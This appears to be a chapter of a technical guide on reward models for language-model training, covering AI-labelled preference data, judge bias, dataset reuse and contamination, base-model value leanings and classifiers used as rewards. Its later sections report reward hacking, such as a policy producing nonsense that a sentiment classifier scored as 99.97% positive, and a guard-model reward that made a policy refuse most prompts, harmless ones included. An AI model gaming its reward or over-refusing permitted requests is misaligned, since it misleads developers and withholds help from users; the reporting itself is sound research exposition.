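The most obvious advantage of machine labels is price. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine labels at equal cost, estimating that $100 buys 76 human-labeled examples or about 9,800 machine-labeled ones. On helpfulness, the machine-labeled data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset, became competitive only at $13,000, where they overtook the best machine-labeled result for two of the three base models. On summarization,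 human-labeled data never matched machine-labeled data.

However, spending more than a few hundred dollars on machine-labeled data brought no further improvement. All of the responses in that data came from one 8-billion-parameter model and all of the labels from one judge, so extra pairs probably added little new information. The human and machine datasets also contained different responses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels. The language model that judged the results agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

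Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and model labels and put both in one training set, but this did not beat the better source alone. Skywork got better results because it used its human labels to guide the models' labeling and to filter the resulting data.

Judges can also be consistent. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge vote 32 times on each pair, randomizing the order of the responses. On average, 91.9% of the votes on helpfulness matched the majority. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), a cheaper and a more expensive Gemini model checked 1,176 answers against known correct ones and agreed 97.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the cheaper model was wrong 15 times and the more expensive one 13 times. Paying for a stronger judge may therefore gain little when the correct answer is available.

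AI feedback is also easier to revise. If a company changes its mind about evasive answers, it can rewrite the principle and have the model relabel its data, whereas human annotators would have to start again with new instructions.

### The case against AI feedback

Random mistakes in a judge's labels largely cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not. More labels only help the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

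To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. Guessing would give 33%, because ties counted as a third option. But on math, code and logic questions, GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses for the team's model than the students did. An expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the students'.

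GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models whose responses it rated, which matters if judges favor their own writing. Earlier studies found that they do, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the measured effect comes from confusion. A model that got a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to that question, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge picked the replacement.

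This accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. But on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-32B still picked its own inferior answer 22.3% of the time, 11.9 percentage points more often than it picked comparable answers from other models. The excess was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and about zero for the smallest. The larger Qwen judges made fewer mistakes of this kind, but a larger share of them came from real self-preference. Most of the judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

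*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favored models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from or one derived from it, or from another model in its family. A team that creates training data with one model and evaluates the result with another from the same family may therefore overstate its progress. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using different model families to write responses, label them and judge the trained models.

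Questions of taste and values are harder, because there may be no single correct label. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the study concluded was too low to replace human evaluation. Labels from one judge applying one set of criteria will also tend to leave out disagreements between people.

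Human involvement doesn't automatically fix this. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. UltraFeedback has a different gap, because its creators did not deliberately include conversations about safety.

### Why many reward models share the same data

Public preference datasets often recombine earlier ones. Skywork used its earlier set of 80,000 pairs as the seed for its 40-million-pair collection. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba included the same set in their training data, along with 8,000 examples from Code-Preference-Pairs. Chen and colleagues combined those two sources with HelpSteer3 and Math-DPO-10K to get about 109,000 pairs. HelpSteer3 is also part of the 82,000-pair mixture in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

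Human labels can come to reflect a model's judgment when a model filters them. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen model evaluate every pair and dropped those where its judgment differed from the existing label. The only human labels left from HelpSteer3 are those that matched Qwen's. A reward model trained on them can't learn from the cases where people saw something that Qwen missed.

Liu and colleagues report that by 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, were built on the same earlier Skywork models or trained on very similar data. Agreement between such models is weak evidence that either is right. When the team filtered data with each of two older Skywork reward models separately, people agreed with 69% and 72% of the labels that were kept. Filtering with both gave 71%, which was no better than using the better model alone.

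A list of dataset names can also make a collection look more varied than it is. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 pairs for a final test. They came from four datasets, but two of these were versions of UltraFeedback, and those two supplied 89% of the pairs. The team treated both versions as one family in part of its analysis. It also removed about 9% of the pairs because their prompts appeared elsewhere in its data.

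A combined dataset is subject to the license terms of all its sources. Skywork included only sources whose terms allowed redistribution, and it records where each came from and what later users must do. Whatever the license on the labels, the responses may also be subject to the terms of the models that wrote them. UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 models, including three commercial ones.

Test questions spread in the same way. If a benchmark's questions are in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization, a problem known as contamination. UltraFeedback's creators took all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so anyone who trains on UltraFeedback or a dataset derived from it needs to check whether those questions are still there. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced a widely used math training set back to the Omni-MATH benchmark and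 found that a coding dataset directly included questions from LiveCodeBench. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) found contamination from five benchmarks across 19 training datasets. One of them, Caco-1.3M, inherited a contamination rate of about 38% from the datasets it incorporated.

Skywork removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. It later searched the prompts and responses for matches as short as five, used a language model to rule out common phrases, and found no further contamination. Such searches find copied text but can miss reworded or translated questions. Tracing where a dataset's examples came from can reveal the risk of contamination without a search of every example, if each team along the way recorded its sources.

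## How much of a reward model's preferences come from its data, and how much from its base model?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can score answers differently if they start from different language models. In controlled experiments, the training data had more effect than the base model on how well a reward model spotted factual errors and off-topic answers, while the base model usually had more effect in mathematics. The base model also influenced how reward models scored answers to questions of value that the data barely covered.

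The Bradley-Terry loss only constrains the score difference between the two answers in each training pair. If no pair compares an answer about freedom with an answer about love, many scoring functions fit the labels equally well. Which one training produces depends partly on how the base model represents the two ideas. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models disagreed more on text unlike their training data when their base models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds than when they came from the same run. Reward models from the same run also tended to overrate the same answers.

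### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model can score any text as a response, even a single token, so researchers can score every token in its vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some were built on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000 tokens, and the others on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000.

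One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

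Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The team suspects this came from the preference data, where such words may appear mostly in rejected, unsafe responses. More common words tended to score higher, which the team tentatively attributes to pretraining, since a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer.

On its own, sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the tokens. When the team added the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard to the analysis, the base model contributed very little. But base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th. These results therefore don't show how much the base model matters in general.

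### Words for agency and communion

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the models' preferences instead of relying on impressions of their top-scoring words. Psychologists have long sorted human concerns into *agency*, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). The team took 263 words from published dictionaries of these two categories, had the same ten reward models score them as answers to 54 questions, and compared the words' ranks instead of their raw scores.

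Of the questions, 27 were about the best thing and 27 about the worst. The positive questions covered every combination of three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three scopes (such as "ever" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The negative questions followed the same pattern.

On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so Llama-based models probably do not simply give agency words high scores whatever the question.

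The averages for the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the families overlap heavily. If both sets of ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the family with the higher average would exceed a random draw from the other about 61% of the time. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while those for Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

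A second dictionary, of words for moral concerns, gave less clear results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the families may differ in how they score the words regardless of the question.

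Comparing these ten models can't isolate the base model's effect, because other people built them with various methods and data. Three of the four Gemma-based models also have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the differences between the two groups.

### The same difference before any reward training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should already be present in them. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to agency and communion nouns as answers to the 54 questions. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

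They also compared the two models across all the tokens they share. As in DPO, they treated the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as a reward, in this case the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million between the two models, its log-ratio is 6.9, but its weighted score is only about 0.000003. A word that rises from 20% to 50% has a log-ratio of 0.9 and a weighted score of 0.32.

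Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team then compared seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap generally widened as the models got larger. This comparison used only the "greatest thing ever" question, so it is good evidence about those two words but weaker evidence about agency and communion as a whole.

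### Training two reward models on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. The team trained one pair of models on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. It saved each model every 1,000 training steps and used each saved version to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question.

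With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model moved towards "families" and "marriages". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained between the two models, and further passes over the same data would probably not have closed it.

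The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. By that standard, HelpSteer3, with roughly 40,000, would be too small, and so would the earlier Skywork set that many reward models share.

That threshold does not hold for every base model. In an exploratory run, the team added a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after 106,000 Unified Feedback comparisons.

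The team also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method may explain this gap. That group kept the base model's text-predicting layer and added a loss term that preserved the model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its leanings. The result shows that a large dataset doesn't always close the gap, but it doesn't contradict the figure of 100,000 for ordinary training.

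The team's method may also have preserved some of the base model. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might close the gap with less data. But the team's models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the difference between the underlying language models grew with size, so larger reward models might need more data.

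### From single words to whole answers

One-word answers make it possible to test every option, but preference datasets consist mostly of full responses. A bare "Freedom" is very different from anything in the training pairs, and the base model should matter most on such unfamiliar inputs. The one-word tests probably overstate the base model's influence on ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues looked at longer answers in 2025, using an automated search for token sequences with extremely high or low scores. Love and life again scored highest. But the search started from a single Gemma-based reward model, so it can't show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differ on longer text.

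Neither study trained a policy against the reward models. The nearest evidence is from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, then tested the policies on awkward social situations. In one, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates one star out of five, and the policy picks what the speaker would say. From many such choices, they estimated how much weight each policy gave to being informative and to being kind.

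Policies trained on UltraFeedback gave more weight to information, while those trained on HH-RLHF gave more to kindness. But Qwen weighted information more heavily than Llama with every dataset and algorithm tested. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. This experiment varied the policy's base model, not a reward model's, so it shows only that a policy's starting point has a similarly lasting effect. Each run also made only one pass through the preference data.

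### Where the data matters more, and where the base model does

A reward model picks up more than values from its base model. It also needs to recognize wrong facts and faulty calculations. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, preference data and training settings. On most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

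The two preference datasets are the earlier Skywork set, which has about 80,000 pairs, and the Tulu set from the Allen Institute for AI, which has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The table shows the best reward model for each combination. "Focus" measures whether the model prefers answers that address the question. The average also includes two areas not shown.

| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus | Average |
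|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 70.5 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
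| | Skywork | 62.9 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 |

The data matters more than the base model for factuality. Switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowers each base model's factuality score by 8 to 13 points, while the three base models trained on both datasets are within 1.4 points of each other. Skywork data raises focus scores by 7 to 22 points and safety scores by 5 to 7. Combining the datasets gives the best average for every base model.

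In math, the base model matters more. When trained on both datasets, the Qwen-based model scores 71.6 and the Tulu-based one 57.9. Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model has an overwhelming effect on math performance, and note that Qwen's language models are themselves strong at math. The table supports a weaker claim, because the three base models are only about two points apart when trained on Tulu data alone. The math test also has just 183 questions, so the Qwen-based model's lead over the best 70-billion-parameter model (71.6 against 69.9) is only three questions.

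The comparison is slightly uneven, because the team did most of its early tuning on the Tulu model and then reported the best result for each combination. Still, the base model's effect also appears with a much larger dataset. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but on RewardBench 2 the one built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 8B averages 78.4. They score almost the same in math, while the Llama-based model leads by 16 points on following precise instructions.

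Reward models also slightly favour responses from their own base model. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues also found biases towards the styles of particular models when they tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another*.

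### Choosing a different base model

Developers have often chosen Llama as the base for reward models without comparing alternatives. In December 2024, at least half of the top 30 reward models on the original RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same small human-labeled dataset, HelpSteer2, and tuned the learning rate for each model.

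Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%, depending on the size group and the type of reward model. These are relative gains, so 14% would take a score of 70 to about 80. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better than their Llama counterparts. The team warns that the results might differ with larger datasets. A reward model trained on less preference data depends more on what its base model has already learned, so 14% may be near the high end of what developers with plenty of data could gain.

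Picking a good base model in advance is hard. Scores on several standard language model tests correlated strongly with reward model performance, at 0.8 or above, but the top models on any one test often did not make the best reward models. A formula combining four test scores with the number of parameters did better than any single test.

The base model's own fine-tuning also matters. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built on the version that had only been pretrained scored 72.9, and the one built on a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. After further preference tuning and reinforcement learning of the base model, the score fell to 80.2. Malik and colleagues started from the same series of checkpoints with far more preference data and found no such decline, with averages of 68.2 after supervised fine-tuning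 and 68.7 after the later stages. Both teams found that the pretrained version was the worst starting point.

### What a user inherits along with the training data

Suppose a team downloads a reward model and knows only that it was trained on the Skywork preference set. The team can reasonably expect the model to be good at rejecting off-topic answers and weaker at catching factual errors. The team can't predict the model's math ability nearly as well, and can't tell which language model's style it favors or how it will rank answers on matters that few of the training pairs cover.

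The base model may also bring in preference data that the reward model's developer doesn't know about. Most of the base models in these experiments had already been tuned to follow instructions, and Meta tuned its Llama Instruct models partly on unreleased preference data. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same two public datasets, the one built on Meta's pretrained Llama averaged 64.9 and the one built on the Instruct version averaged 72.8. A reward model built on the Instruct version therefore reflects Meta's fine-tuning choices as well as the published labels, even if every pair its developer used is public.

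The choice of base model matters for training. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much better when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. The base model's name is usually easy to find, but it isn't enough to predict which answers the reward model will favor. A team that plans to retrain a reward model on a newer base can score the same answers with both versions and read the cases where the rankings differ. The team would miss those differences if it only checked that the benchmark scores were similar, because two models can get the same number of questions right and still disagree about questions that have no right answer.

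## Why can an ordinary classifier serve as a reward model?

In reinforcement learning, a reward model only has to return a number for each response. Training does not depend on how the reward model computes that number, so a developer can use a classifier built to sort product reviews or flag abusive comments.

### The policy gradient

A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, and the gradient is the direction of change that raises the objective fastest. For one prompt $x$, the expected reward of a policy with weights $\theta$ is a sum over every response it could write:

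$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each response is, but a given response still gets the same score. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

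*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the middle step the log-derivative trick. It uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ to turn a sum over all possible responses into an average over the policy's own responses, which a developer can estimate from a few samples. Each sample contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its score, so the calculation doesn't use the gradient of the score.

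Suppose a policy can write only two responses, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of the first to $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ both are equally likely, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The developer samples one of each, and they score 2.0 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its derivative gives 1.0 and −0.25, which average 0.375. Adding 0.375 to $\theta$ raises the first response's probability from 50% to 59%. The calculation would be the same whether the scores came from a classifier, a spreadsheet or a person.

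If both samples had been the second response, the estimate would have been −0.25, and the update would have made the worse response more likely because its score is positive. Such errors cancel over many samples, but they make training noisy. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes this noise to using the raw reward. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from each score. In the leave-one-out version that Lambert describes, the baseline is the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. One sample of each response then gives adjusted scores of 1.5 and −1.5, and two identical samples produce no update. The average update over all possible draws is still 0.375.

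Some methods do need a gradient through the scorer. They calculate how the score would change if the output changed slightly, then pass this back to the generator. This suits images because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so for text, developers replace each sampled token with a weighted blend of tokens, often using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The resulting gradient is less noisy and shows which parts of the response affected the score. But the developer needs the scorer's weights, enough memory to compute gradients through both networks, and a scorer that can read the blended tokens. A program that runs unit tests doesn't meet these conditions. Neither does a classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", because a small change in the output usually doesn't change its verdict.

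### Classifying pairs and classifying single texts

A Bradley-Terry reward model is itself a classifier. Its network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, and the last layer multiplies them by weights $w$ to get the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the loss in a form that makes the connection visible. The chance that the first response wins is

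$$\sigma\big(w \cdot [f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)]\big)$$

Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the difference between two responses. A sentiment classifier applies the same method to one text, with the probability of "positive" given by $\sigma(w \cdot f(y) + b)$.

However, a sentiment label puts a text in a category regardless of the alternatives, while a preference label records only that one response was preferred to another, and both may be bad. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the classifier's score also has a natural zero, set by the constant $b$, where both categories are equally likely. Where that zero falls depends on the training data, and Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on a balanced set of positive and negative reviews.

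A preference reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, while many sentiment and toxicity classifiers take only the text they are rating. Such a sentiment classifier can therefore score a cheerful answer just as highly when it doesn't address the prompt.

A classifier's score is easy to misread as a measure of how positive a text is, when it is an estimate of how likely the text is to be positive. A text that scores 60% could be lukewarm or sarcastic, for example, while a mildly positive review can score 99% if it is clearly positive. Training a language model to raise this score favors text that is easy to classify as positive, which may not be what the developer wanted.

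The percentages can also be wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident and rely on shortcut features of the text. One classifier, Qwen3Guard, had a calibration error of 0.138, meaning its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. The paper's own classifier, which compares how well each label explains the whole text, had an error of 0.088.

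### Probability or log-odds

A developer can use either a classifier's log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, or its probability, $p$, as the reward. The classifier computes the log-odds first and converts them to a probability with the sigmoid function. Texts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009 in probability but by about 2.3 in log-odds. In the exact solution with $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.009 multiplies the odds of the better text by 1.009, while a gap of 2.3 multiplies them by 10. Using the probability as the reward therefore does almost nothing to improve the policy once its responses score near the top.

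The choice makes no difference to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. GRPO's rescaling partly corrects for the difference in scale, but the spacing still matters. The table shows the adjusted scores, or advantages, for a group of three responses:

| Probability | Log-odds | Advantage using probabilities | Advantage using log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
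| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.73 | 1.07 |

With probabilities, the two good responses get nearly equal credit. With log-odds, the best one gets four times as much as the second.

Developers have built rewards from both classifiers' probabilities and their raw scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used the probabilities from an emotion classifier with 87% accuracy directly as rewards. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trained a small classifier to detect sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then removed the sigmoid so that the score would be continuous and symmetrical around zero. It combined this score with the original reward to discourage sycophancy.

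Using the logarithm of the probability $p$ as the reward strongly discourages clear failures but barely separates good responses, because the logarithm falls steeply as $p$ approaches zero and is nearly flat near one. At $\beta = 1$, the exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $p$. If the classifier's probabilities are right, Bayes' rule shows that the result is the starting model's distribution restricted to the desired category.

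Log-odds are risky as a reward mainly because they have no upper limit. The reward keeps rising as the policy pushes the classifier's probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, even though differences that small may reflect quirks of the classifier's training data more than anything a reader would notice.

### Sentiment, toxicity and entailment

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. They trained a small network on Amazon reviews, used its log-odds as the reward, and tuned GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books. They also used the classifier to choose among continuations and trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, this worked nearly as well as using the classifier's score directly.

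When asked to pick the most positive and happy continuation, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the classifier-trained one in 77% of cases. This may be because the classifier-trained model's text can read like a hotel review instead of part of the story. In one tense scene, a character rises to her feet as calmly as possible, and the classifier-trained model continues, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The model trained on human comparisons has the characters smile at each other.

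Toxicity classifiers work as rewards in the same way. Developers train them on comments that people have marked as abusive or acceptable, and the reward is the score for the acceptable category. Some developers run the classifier locally, and others call a remote service such as Perspective API. Almost any bland text is non-toxic, so this reward can measure only a small part of what makes an answer good.

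Entailment classifiers come closer to measuring quality, because they read two texts and predict whether the first supports the second. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used one to reward summaries of BBC news articles. The reward, given once at the end of each summary, was the log-probability that the article supported it. They added a KL penalty at two strengths and used a lower sampling temperature with the heavier one.

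| | Before | Lighter penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The classifier was a useful reward even though nobody had trained it on preferences between summaries. With reinforcement learning, human raters judged twice as many summaries fully supported, and the shorter summaries also covered the important points better. Using the same classifier only to filter the supervised training data, without reinforcement learning, raised the share judged fully supported to just 31.3%.

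The classifier accepted almost all of one model's summaries, but people rejected over 40% of that model's summaries. The raters marked down any slight deviation, which explains part of the gap. The rest comes from errors that the classifier misses. For example, one summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, but the article didn't mention this. Most of the errors that Roit and colleagues examined were small additions like this. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so training could not remove them.

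The team also looked at 60 cases where the verdict changed between two training checkpoints. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. Leaving things out is an easy way to avoid being wrong, and a reward for accuracy alone doesn't penalize it.

### A safety classifier as the whole reward

Guard models, the modern successors to toxicity classifiers, check prompts and responses for many kinds of harm. Developers mostly use them to filter a chatbot's traffic, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using one to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. In the first version, the reward was 1 if the guard model labeled both the reasoning and the answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise.

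The training prompts were harmful requests. The team removed any prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, because subtracting the baseline from equal scores leaves no training signal. The table gives the results with the model's reasoning mode off. The team measured safety with another guard model, WildGuard, and with a large Qwen model as an LLM judge, to avoid grading the policy with its own reward.

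| Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (LLM judge) | Refusals | Win rate on ArenaHard-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard model only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Guard model and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the guard model alone, the policy learned to refuse nearly everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a high refusal rate is partly appropriate. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

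The second version used the score of a separate helpfulness reward model, but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. An unhelpful refusal therefore usually still scored higher than an unsafe answer, and a safe answer that engaged with the request scored higher than both. Refusals fell below their original level. The safety gain is less certain than the WildGuard figure suggests, since the LLM judge still rated 13.5% of responses unsafe. With reasoning mode on, the model's score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, dropped from 55.9% to 51.2%.

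A guard model can be enough on its own in some settings. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) found that the smallest model it trained came to refuse almost everything, while the guard-only reward gave the best results for mid-sized models. The guard-only reward also did at least as well as a reward model used alone. The team conjectures that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimize the reward. A larger policy may more easily find responses that are both safe and useful.

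### When nonsense gets a high score

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their sentiment experiment, the policy responded to different book excerpts with the same nonsensical string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this text average log-odds of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

The classifier had learned to tell happy customers from unhappy ones in reviews written by people. That task didn't require it to recognize incoherent text, and words such as "easily" presumably appear more often in good reviews. Training could exploit this weakness without access to the classifier's weights. The policy generated a huge number of samples, and each update made the higher-scoring ones more likely until the text no longer resembled anything in the classifier's training data. The team also tried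 a bonus for varied output, but the text was still incoherent, only more varied.

A KL penalty fixed this problem and made the continuations readable English. The penalty preserves fluency whatever the reward is, as the same team discovered when a bug reversed the reward's sign in another run. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write it fluently in response to innocent prompts.

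The penalty needs tuning because a heavier one is not always better. Roit and colleagues got their best-liked summaries with the lighter penalty, although the change in sampling temperature may have contributed. The heavier penalty also didn't stop their smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, from learning to write summaries half as long as the reference ones. The starting model used for the penalty was equally small, and the team suspects it was too weak to assign uninformative summaries a low probability.

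A second reward component can penalize what the classifier misses, as the helpfulness score did for Qwen3-4B, but it must be reliable itself. Zhang and colleagues averaged a Bradley-Terry reward model with a second model that rated attributes such as correctness and verbosity. When they trained a policy with PPO on unfamiliar prompts, the combination resisted overoptimisation better than two earlier remedies. In best-of-N sampling it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone, which the team blames on the attribute model's much smaller training set. Training one shared network to produce both scores gave better results in both settings. A larger reward model scored the outputs in all of these comparisons, so they don't directly measure human preferences.

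**Retraining on the policy's own text** addresses the cause of the problem, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model trained on human comparisons. For the first, they used only labels on the original model's text. For the second, they retrained the reward model 19 times as they collected labels on the policy's latest text. People preferred summaries from the second version's policy 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. For sentiment and descriptive style, the two versions were about equal, perhaps because the policy needed less feedback to learn a style.

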